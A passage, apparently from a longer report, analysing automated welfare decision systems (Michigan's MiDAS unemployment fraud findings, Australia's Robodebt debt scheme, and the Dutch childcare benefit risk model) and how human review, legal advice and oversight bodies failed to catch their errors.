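The child welfare agencies in the earlier sections gave risk scores to staff, who then made a decision. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further by using software to automatically accuse people of fraud, bill them and start collecting the money. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) produced tens of thousands of fraud findings, most of which the agency later reversed. Staff took part in some of the findings but not others, which allows a rare comparison of one system with and without human involvement.

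### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

In Michigan, unemployment fraud means an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional misstatement or omission. MiDAS could not judge intent and relied on fixed rules instead, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit by five claimants.

The process usually began with a cross-match of the benefits a person had drawn against the wages that employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to list earnings for each of the quarter's 13 weeks. If an employer did not, MiDAS spread the quarterly total evenly across the weeks, as in the first section's example of the cleaner. Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. The agency demanded back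 $362 for each of the 13 weeks, or $4,706, and added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824.

After a mismatch, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of possible answers. Anyone who chose "I needed the money", or replied that someone else had filed or reported for them, was found to have committed fraud even if they had denied any intent to deceive. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by mail. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS found fraud by default. As in Australia's Robodebt scheme, the burden of proof fell on the recipient.

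A claimant's failure to reply was poor evidence of fraud. MiDAS checked six years of past claims, so its notices often went to people who had long since stopped dealing with the agency. Those who had chosen email got a message that told them to check their online account but did not mention fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, the agency kept writing to the same address.

A fraud finding brought a penalty of two or four times the overpayment, depending on its size, plus interest of 1 percent a month. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the agency could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

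The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to make fraud findings, which they considered "too punitive" for claimants. The designers treated this reluctance as a problem to remove, though it might have served as a check on the software.

### Grant Bauserman's case

The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019) describes the case of Grant Bauserman, who drew benefits until March 2014 after leaving a job at Eaton Aeroquip. In October 2014, the agency asked both him and Eaton about suspected unreported earnings. Bauserman answered the questionnaire, and both he and Eaton said he had not worked there while on benefits.

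On December 3 the agency found fraud anyway and told Bauserman he owed $19,910. He appealed online the next day. Over the following months he sent several letters, two of which included an explanation from Eaton that a single payment in 2014 was for work done in 2013. The state's hearings office sent the appeal back to the agency, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In June 2015 the agency took his state and federal tax refunds.

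Bauserman sued on September 9, 2015. Three weeks later, the agency declared its findings void, and it has since returned the money. Anyone who read Eaton's reply, which the agency had requested before making the finding, could have questioned this case-level error. The agency had further chances to correct it when Bauserman appealed and when the letters arrived.

### What the state found when it looked back

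Michigan's Auditor General criticized the system three times. In July 2015 the office found that the agency handled undeliverable mail poorly. An audit in February 2016 showed that judges had upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that claimants appealed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92 percent included findings that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so not all were reversed outright. In April 2016 the Auditor General reported that the agency needed to do more to gather evidence before finding fraud and to explain its reasons to claimants. The office classed this as its most serious type of problem.

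The agency also re-examined its fraud findings, starting with the fully automated ones. It reviewed 22,427 and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The widely quoted 93 percent error rate comes from this review.

The agency then reviewed fraud findings in which staff had played some part. It reported interim results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and final results for both groups in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

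| Review | Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | Software with staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final figures exclude 4,955 cases already settled on appeal. For fully automated findings, 85 percent is the better estimate because it is based on far more cases. If the first batch was part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest.

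### What the comparison can show

The error rate was 85 percent for fully automated findings and 44 percent for those with human involvement. Part of this gap probably reflects which cases staff handled, since the state agency did not assign them at random. In a 2015 monitoring report, the U.S. Department of Labor found that most of the fraud findings it examined were automatic ones against people who had not returned the questionnaire. The state agency's reviewers later overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, so the fully automated group probably contained many more findings that they had to reverse, whatever the claimant had done.

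The agency said that most people whose fraud findings were reversed had still received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85 percent is therefore best understood as the share of fraud accusations the agency could not support. Some of the findings it upheld may also have been wrong, since it was reviewing its own work.

The reviews also covered only findings of fraud, so they left out claimants whom investigators had cleared. The figures therefore omit the successes of human review. Suppose both groups started with 15 sound accusations and 85 false ones in every 100, and investigators confirmed all the sound ones. To get the reversal rate down to 44 percent, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 people wrongly accused, leaving 12 false findings out of 27, which would be very effective oversight. But the rate could also be 44 percent if investigators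 cleared nobody and received stronger cases. The agency did not report with its results how many people investigators cleared, which is the number needed to tell these explanations apart.

It is also unclear what counted as staff involvement. A person could carry out any step, including clerical ones, except generating the questionnaire. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in answers that Pak had handwritten in 2012 and opened the fraud cases. The cases closed about four hours later, and the word "batch" beside the entry indicated an automatic step. Yet one employee testified that she saw no evidence of automatic adjudication, and another swore that she had decided the cases herself.

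The agency's own totals vary just as widely. In its 2017 review, the agency attributed 64 percent of the findings to software alone. It also estimated that only about 14.8 percent had potentially resulted from what the claimants' lawyers called "auto-adjudication". If the agency put many cases in the wrong group, the comparison may misstate how much difference staff made.

Even a finding that a person clearly made could go wrong in the same way as an automatic one. Staff names appear beside all but one of the steps in Michelle Davison's file, and an examiner swore that he had made the decision and his manager had approved it. The agency had sent its questionnaire to Davison's old address, and a later notice sent there came back undeliverable. When Davison phoned in December 2014 to unlock her online account, she gave the agency her new address, a homeless shelter. Nobody resent the questionnaire,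 and in January the agency found that she had committed fraud. She won a late appeal in 2017.

Staff who decided cases used the same decision trees as the software, which probably explains many of their errors. In the interim review, averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals, or about a third of the staff-involved findings reviewed. The Department of Labor did not disallow this use of averaging until later, so staff who accepted such evidence were following the agency's practice at the time. An examiner could have noticed that 13 identical weekly wages were unlikely, but would have needed permission to reject them and time to call the employer.

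Another 15 percent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and 7.5 percent involved information that arrived after the decision. A phone call or a longer deadline might have prevented many of these errors.

The comparison therefore cannot show how much staff helped. But their involvement was a weak safeguard, because the agency reversed almost 10,000 of the findings that had gone to an investigator. Adding staff does little to correct a faulty rule if they have to apply it too.

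### Fewer staff and a growing queue of appeals

Rachael Kohl, a law professor who has represented people accused by MiDAS, writes in *Automated Stategraft* that Michigan laid off many of the agency's staff in favor of computerized processes. The remaining staff also had old cases to clear. CSG estimated in a September 2014 report, cited by Government Technology, that tasks left over from before MiDAS made up 33 percent of the agency's workload, and it expected the backlog to continue.

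MiDAS could issue findings overnight, but each appeal needed a judge and a hearing. The appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Automation thus moved much of the checking from the agency to judges and to claimants who took time off work for hearings. An advocate told FOX 17 that some of those hearings ended in a dismissal as soon as everyone had arrived.

The layoffs and the extra fraud findings could each have lengthened the queue, so their effects are hard to separate. The evidence on phone lines is weaker still because it comes from years later. Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020) reports that auditors examined 311,186 calls from August 2018 to June 2019 and found that the agency still had trouble answering its phones.

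The agency had a financial reason not to examine the fraud findings closely. Kohl writes that its penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year of the launch. Managers could have treated the sudden increase as a reason to check a sample of findings, but they could also have seen it as a sign of success.

### How outsiders exposed the errors

Claimants' lawyers and advocates saw many cases, so they could recognize a pattern in what looked to each claimant like an isolated mistake. In April 2015 a group of claimants, backed by the United Auto Workers union and the Sugar Law Center, sued state officials in *Zynda v. Arwood*. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August.

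In its November monitoring report, the Department of Labor concluded that Michigan had broken federal law. Among other things, the state had found fraud without staff to assess intent, relied on estimated wages and failed to explain its suspicions. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the agency's first review, which produced the 93 percent figure, led US Representative Sander Levin to call for a review of every automated finding. In February 2017, the state settled *Zynda* and agreed to review findings made while the automatic process was running. By August it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

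Bauserman's separate suit for damages took much longer. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants had six months to sue from the date the agency first took their money, which excluded many of them. In 2022 it ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that the state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million and that a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that only a little over 3,000 of the 9,989 people who came forward were due to be paid.

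The federal suit achieved less. In 2020 the court found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures fell short of basic due process, but it refused to let the five claimants represent everyone affected because the system had failed people in too many different ways. In 2023 an appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the suit, without deciding whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending then.

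### Fraud checks since 2015

The agency said that from August 2015 only trained staff made fraud findings. Lawyers initially doubted this, and in May 2016 John Philo of the Sugar Law Center told Michigan Public (2016) that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically. The agency later created an investigations division and began rewriting its letters, and Michigan's legislature cut the maximum penalty from 400 to 100 percent of the overpayment. Kohl reports that the agency still treated findings as final if nobody had appealed in time, and still took wages from some people on that basis.

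The Covid-19 pandemic tested the new arrangement by bringing far more claims than staff could handle. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in a statement that it grew from about 650 staff to nearly 3,000 when call volumes were more than 150 times the normal level. WNMU-FM's *State audit* (2022) reports that auditors found the agency had not properly checked the backgrounds of more than 5,500 new employees. These recruits could see claimants' Social Security numbers, so the fast hiring created its own fraud risk.

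From January 2020 to early December 2022, the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed almost all of them after a manual review, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. It also recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed most of them partly through rules in MiDAS. Limited staff time may explain the difference. Under the first section's capacity calculation, at 40 minutes each, the referrals would take about 1,300 hours a week, or 52 reviewers each spending 25 hours a week on reviews. The investigations would take about 9,150 hours a week, or 366 reviewers.

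About 800,000 investigations were still open at the end of that period, and in nearly 80 percent of them the agency had made no payments on the claim. Withholding payment avoids creating false debts like those of 2013 to 2015 and can stop an impostor, but a claimant who is wrongly flagged then has to wait for benefits while unemployed.

In November 2026, Michigan replaced its old system with MiUI. Officials say the new system automates routine tasks so that staff can give more attention to complex claims (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). Whether this protects claimants will depend on which cases the agency treats as routine, because under MiDAS it treated unanswered questionnaires that way.

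## Australia's Robodebt: removing staff from debt decisions

Australia's Robodebt scheme, like Michigan's system, treated averaged income as evidence of a debt, but it affected far more people. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, used the scheme to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former recipients. Its designers wanted most cases to be handled without staff.

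Former judge Catherine Holmes led the royal commission into Robodebt, which reported in July 2023. In her overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she describes the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". Several safeguards could have stopped it, including staff, lawyers, a tribunal and an ombudsman. Many of them identified the fault, but the scheme continued for four years.

### How officers checked debts before 2015

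Human Services had long compared the income that recipients declared with the pay that employers reported to the tax office. The department treated a mismatch as a reason for a compliance officer to review the file, not as a debt. It selected only about 20,000 files a year for review, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but usually with that person's agreement and other evidence that the pay was regular.

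Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by making the tax office's figure enough to raise a debt unless the recipient disproved it. Tenille Collins, an official who worked on the proposal, told the commission that the important difference was that "we weren't even going to attempt to go to employers", according to The New Daily (2023).

The department's letters told people to explain the discrepancy online, and staff deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number. The scheme reached back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Human Services also added a 10 percent penalty to debts without considering whether it had legal grounds.

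The expected savings depended on taking officers out of the process. The government planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the old rate. When the online system went into full operation in September 2016, the department began sending letters questioning 20,000 people a week, as many as its officers had previously checked in a year.

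### How averaging created false debts

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Robodebt instead spread the reported pay evenly over the period the employer had given:

assumed fortnightly income = reported pay ÷ number of fortnights in the period

Employers did not have to report which part of the financial year a person had worked, so the software often divided the person's income equally across the year's 26 fortnights, even when they had worked for only a few months.

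Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses the job. They claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully declare no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those with no earnings.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified, invented rule, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, the person would be entitled to only A$50, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights. The person owes nothing but is assessed as owing A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty.

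The next table compares this person with someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year and hid those earnings while claiming benefits in the second half.

| | Lost the job at mid-year | Worked all year and hid the income |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on the tax record | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Actual income per fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
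| True overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Overpayment found by averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

Their tax records are identical, so no calculation based on annual pay alone could distinguish them. An officer with their payslips could have done so in minutes. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explains in The Conversation that averaging suits people with stable earnings but works badly for those without standard full-time hours, and for students, because the academic year and the tax year differ.

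Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts its staff had calculated manually, and the amounts differed in just over 95 percent of cases. This finding appears in the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the commission's report, a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some of the differences may have been small or in the recipient's favor, but the test did not support using averages without further evidence.

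### The legal advice before the launch

A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 one of its managers, Andrew Whitecross, told Human Services that the department did not support the proposal because it was inaccurate and probably unlawful (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

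In February, Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, its officials had removed any mention of averaging from the proposal for Cabinet. The proposal now stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the plan in March 2015. The commission found that the wording was likely to mislead ministers who had not followed the proposal's development.

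Staff who later questioned averaging were therefore challenging a policy that Cabinet had approved and that the government was counting on for savings.

### Whether staff could reject an averaged figure

In the first version of Robodebt, staff handled the cases. While the department developed the online system, it ran a pilot with 2,600 people and then, from July 2015, a larger manual program. Staff contacted recipients but could raise a debt from the tax data if they did not reply. About 60 percent of people in the pilot did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, but a senior manager stopped the brief.

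In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and the compliance help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to Macdonald, and she also raised her concerns with more senior managers. In January 2017, Campbell assured staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor wrote to her that it had changed dramatically, but the commission found that Campbell did not engage with Taylor's concerns. Taylor retired that July after her warnings went unheeded, according to The Canberra Times.

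An experienced officer had recognized the error in individual files and traced it to the method, but had no power to change the method. A single officer could not have estimated how many debts were wrong, but managers could have by checking a sample of files against payslips.

Review targets discouraged such a check. Karen Harfield, who managed the compliance division, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget required more reviews, according to The New Daily (2022). A later inquiry into officials' conduct found that intimidating leaders had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks, SBS reports. Some senior officials had also delegated unsustainable amounts of work to junior staff.

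After heavy press criticism, the government began in early 2017 to require a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. It also suspended averaging until August 2017 for people who had received a first letter but had not finished their review.

Most of the reviews took place after these changes. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the first online version accounted for 220,439 reviews and the two later versions for 928,751, or about four fifths of the total. Although the changes had restored a human step, between 52 and 66 percent of debts in the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20 still relied on the faulty averaging rule.

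The later process may have prevented some false debts. About 80 percent of the first letters sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt, compared with about 52 percent of people who received a letter under the next version. But that version covered different people, and some may have avoided a debt only because the department suspended averaging or had not finished their review. The figures do not show how often staff rejected an average.

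The staffing of the later versions also made careful checks difficult. The online system worked so badly that the department had to let people speak to someone by phone. The government did not want more permanent public servants, so the department relied increasingly on short-term contracts and, from 2018, on workers from labour hire companies. Many of these recruits would have known only the new process, unlike Taylor, who could compare it with the old one.

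By a rough estimate, the department would have needed about 940 reviewers to check cases properly, each spending 25 hours a week on this work alone. This assumes that contacting a former employer and working through old payslips took three hours per case. The second online version covered 681,292 reviews, or about 7,800 a week if they all fell between February 2017 and the launch of its successor in October 2018.

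That would have been expensive, though perhaps possible for a department already hiring many temporary staff. The evidence that staff lacked authority is stronger than the evidence that they lacked time. Officials defended averaging as a "last resort" for people who had not supplied better information, so when someone did not answer a letter, the officer was expected to raise a debt from the averaged figure. An extra hour would have helped little unless the officer had the authority to obtain pay records and to close the case if none arrived.

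### Why vulnerability markers did not protect people

Human Services put markers on the files of people who might need extra help, and it used some of these markers to exclude people from Robodebt or treat them differently. But it decided that the markers for released prisoners and for people with significant caring responsibilities were not relevant.

The markers also depended on staff recording what they learned. In September 2015 the department heard that one man had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, but it did not add a marker to his file. He later died by suicide. The department's internal investigation missed this omission, and the commission criticized the investigation as superficial. The commission also heard evidence about other suicides and was confident that there had been more it did not know of.

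An officer who phoned a recipient might have noticed distress that was not on file. The system checked only for markers in the records, so it missed any distress that had not been recorded.

### Tribunal rulings that changed single cases

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but the notices did not explain how the department had calculated it. Several tribunal members set debts aside in 2016 and 2017 because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. A ruling on March 8, 2017 found averaging unlawful for this reason. The department did not appeal, and the manager of its appeals branch accepted at the inquiry that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct.

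Human Services followed the tribunal's order in each case but kept using averages in all the others. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so recipients could not cite rulings that others had won. Under the two departments' arrangements, Human Services should have referred such rulings to Social Services for a possible appeal.

In 2018, Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal, published an article arguing that the debts had no legal proof. The article and the ruling in one case prompted Social Services to consult a law firm, Clayton Utz. In August the firm advised in a draft that the department could not use averaged tax data to determine what someone was entitled to. Officials never asked for a final version or acted on the draft, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

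### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice and supplied a new opinion supporting averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman's office asked again, officials sent the earlier advice and falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the scheme to address it.

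In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical problems but accepted that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited this report in answer to critics for the next two years. In 2019 the Ombudsman planned to raise the legal doubts in a follow-up report but removed that section after Renée Leon, then head of Human Services, said the legal position was not uncertain. The commission found her statement misleading but did not suggest she had acted in bad faith.

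The Ombudsman's review did harm because critics who pointed to wrong debts then had to explain why an independent investigator had found the rules sound. The review was less independent than it appeared, since the Ombudsman had relied largely on the departments' account of the law.

### The court cases and refunds

Two women took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, Human Services obtained other evidence and reduced the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It had responded to tribunal rulings in much the same way, correcting the individual debt but continuing to use averaging.

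The case nevertheless led the department to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person earned a steady income. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, with a court declaration to the same effect. On November 19, 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts from this data alone, and it closed the scheme in June 2020.

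The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme affected 433,000 people. The New Daily (2024) reports that the government settled a class action in November 2020 for A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation. That figure probably overlaps with the refunds, since it includes repayments.

Some people who received refunds had probably been overpaid benefits, so the refunds, like Michigan's reversals, cannot be used to count false debts.

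### Whether automation was to blame

One could object that Robodebt was a legal and political failure that offers few lessons about automation. Averaging was unlawful whether a person or a computer did it, and the software followed its instructions. Staff applied the same rule by hand in 2015, and the commission found that this manual program had already greatly increased the use of averaging. Officials hid the legal problem from Cabinet. The commission found that the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question. Morrison told the inquiry that he had not been made aware of officials' discussions about whether the scheme was lawful.

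A lawful version of the scheme could have used software to find discrepancies and officers to check them, as the department had done for years. But a large enough team of officers would have produced the same false debts if they had to follow the averaging rule.

Automation still affected how many debts the department could raise and how easily anyone could stop them. Under the old process, officers had to spend several hours on each case and could reach only 20,000 files a year, which limited the damage from any mistake. They also had to look at pay records, which would have exposed a false average. Removing the officers eliminated both the work needed to raise each debt and the check on whether it was right. The government adopted the scheme largely because of the savings this promised.

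Officials also needed others to stay silent or uninformed. If the earlier legal advice had reached Cabinet, the government would probably have had to seek new legislation, which the commission thought would have met opposition in parliament and among the public. Neither better software nor a rule requiring an officer to approve each debt would have solved that problem.

### Recommendations and reforms since 2023

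The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would have to give people a clear way to seek review, explain in plain language on their websites how they use automation, and make their algorithms and business rules available to independent experts. A new or existing body would have the power to audit the systems for fairness, bias and ease of use.

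Publishing the rules could have made a large difference to Robodebt, because an outside expert could have recognized the fault from the averaging formula alone. A right of review was less effective on its own, since recipients already had one and the department ignored the tribunal's decisions. The commission therefore also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings, that departments bring them to the attention of senior officials, and that public servants have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. It called for better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and for managers to respond.

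In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and committed to a legal framework for automated decisions. It rejected a separate proposal to end the special secrecy of Cabinet documents. In 2026 it moved to regulate automated decisions, with the Attorney-General in charge, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on September 7, 2026. According to OPAX's parliamentary tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable. It would also generally prevent agencies from automating judgments that involve discretion. Wright (2026) notes in *No more Robodebt* that automated decisions are spreading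 in aged care and disability services. The bill is unlikely to pass without government support.

Chaney's bill would also prohibit unlawful automation, but Robodebt was already unlawful, so a second prohibition might have changed little. A published risk assessment would have been harder to evade, as long as someone outside the department had checked it against real cases.

A law covering compensation from another Robodebt class action, known as *Knox*, received royal assent on September 18, 2026, and took effect the next day. According to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), it exempts the payments from the income tests for benefits so that recipients do not lose benefits because of them.

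The findings against individuals have had limited consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) examined six people referred by the royal commission and found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial.

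Australia still automates welfare penalties. According to Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, the employment department planned to resume some of the most severe penalties in late October 2026, more than two years after it began suspending them over faulty software and failures to follow policy. The department promised software changes and better guidance and training for staff. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had corrected the unlawful decisions.

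## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: reviewing flags without reasons

In the Netherlands, an official reviewed the childcare benefit applications that the tax authority's software flagged, but did not know why it had flagged them. Robodebt's designers had tried to remove human review. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software contributed to the scandal, though harsh repayment rules and investigations of whole groups of parents probably did more damage.

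### How the model selected applications

About 583,000 Dutch households were receiving childcare benefit in 2020. The benefit covers up to 96 percent of childcare costs for parents on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The tax authority's benefits division pays it in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a mistake on the form can leave parents owing money. In 2013 the division introduced a predictive model, which it called the risk classification model, to find applications likely to contain mistakes. The division's director said the aim was to correct mistakes early and spare parents large repayments.

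*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the model in detail. The division trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new ones. Training produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Each month the model used the scorecard to give each new application or change a score from 0 to 1. An application had to score on several indicators to get a high total.

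Applications with low scores went through automatically. Those with the highest scores went to an official, who could check the data, phone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to an office. The division could hold back payment in the meantime. According to one account given to investigators, officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The division also said that officials checked, in principle, all applications scoring above 0.8 and then those with the next highest scores.

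If the number of reviews was 100 a month, they would take about 67 hours at the 40 minutes each assumed in the first section. One reviewer with 25 hours a week could handle that. The division also adjusted the number of manual checks to the staff it had, so lack of time was probably not the main weakness of these reviews.

### How nationality affected the score

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being one raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. The model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, and it did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

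Citizenship was a poor test of entitlement. A German parent registered with a Dutch municipality and a Ghanaian parent with a valid residence permit could both claim the benefit. The model did not take registration or permits into account, so it gave both parents a higher risk score than a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical application. The regulator pointed out that an indicator combining nationality with residence status would have predicted entitlement better and relied less on nationality.

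Scorecards show that the division used the indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority says its use began in 2013. The division dropped it after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications, and did not give fairness as the reason.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the indicator discriminated by nationality, but found too little evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls it racial profiling. The two agree on how the model worked but apply different tests. The regulator asked whether the division had meant to distinguish people by race or could have foreseen that it would. Amnesty treats nationality as part of ethnicity and also cites officials' prejudice, including one official's description of families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". The government replied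 to Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That defense is weak because the answer to the citizenship question changed the score.

Training the model on past cases could also have reinforced a bias. Suppose that two groups each submit 1,000 applications, 100 of them incorrect. Officials check 200 applications from the first group and 400 from the second, and find 20 and 40 errors. If the division counts every unchecked application as correct, the second group appears to make twice as many mistakes. A model trained on these records would direct more checks to the second group, even though both groups have the same error rate. An official reviewing a single file could not see this bias, because it appears only in the aggregate.

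### What the official knew

The tax authority told the regulator in writing that the official handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. The official also could not see which indicators had produced the score. Amnesty makes the same point but relies on the regulator's report, so its account is not independent confirmation. Still, the tax authority had little reason to invent a detail that made it look bad.

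Reviewers can test a flag if they know the reason for it. Suppose the screen shows that the childcare is 90 kilometers from the family's home. The official can ask about the distance, learn that the mother works near the childcare, and approve the application. Without a reason, the official does not know what to ask about, so no single answer can clear the parent. The obvious approach is then to search the file until something looks wrong and assume that the software detected the same thing.

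Such a search was likely to succeed because childcare benefit had many conditions. If an honest parent has a 95 percent chance of meeting each of ten paperwork requirements, the chance of meeting all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. An official who looks for any fault will therefore find one in about 40 percent of honest parents' files, compared with 5 percent when checking a single specified requirement. These figures are invented, but a 2013 government proposal noted problems with contracts or timesheets at most childminding agencies and for most of their parents.

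This explanation of how officials behaved is an inference, because the regulator was investigating the use of nationality, not how reviewers weighed evidence. Staff also do not always agree with a tool that gives no reasons. Allegheny County's screeners could rely on what the caller had told them, whereas a Dutch official had a form, some records and a signal that something in them was wrong.

Parents, like the officials, were not given reasons. Amnesty reports that when parents asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the tax authority consistently refused to explain. An official who did not know why a parent had been flagged could hardly have told them.

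If officials had been shown the reasons, they might also have noticed the indicator "not a Dutch citizen" and could have objected to it immediately. It is less certain that they would have objected, because staff were also searching for fraud by nationality themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they requested data on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Their own analysis found no link between nationality and abuse of the benefit.

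Because an official reviewed the flagged files, the regulator did not subject the model to the European limits on fully automated decisions.

### Why small mistakes became large debts

The model could delay a payment or start a check, but other rules determined what a mistake would cost. The Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), from the lower house of parliament, investigated these rules. If a parent had not paid their full contribution, or a signature was missing, the division could demand back the entire year's benefit.

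Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,500 and a parent on a low income receives 96 percent of it, or €12,000. The parent should pay the other €500 but pays only €300. Under the rule at the time, the parent had to repay the full €12,000. If the benefit had been recalculated as 96 percent of the €12,300 paid for childcare, the debt would have been €192. The strict rule created larger debts for poorer parents because they received larger benefits. A parent on a high income, who received a third of the cost, would have owed about €4,170 for the same mistake.

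The law did not expressly require this. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the division that it could reduce the benefit instead and should assess each case individually, but said a case could also be made for the strict approach. The division chose the strict approach, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, upheld it. The division took the rulings as permission to continue, and the rulings left little room to change course. The court abandoned this position only in October 2019, and the government introduced proportional repayment that December. Parents who appealed before then could lose even if the judge accepted that they had made an honest mistake.

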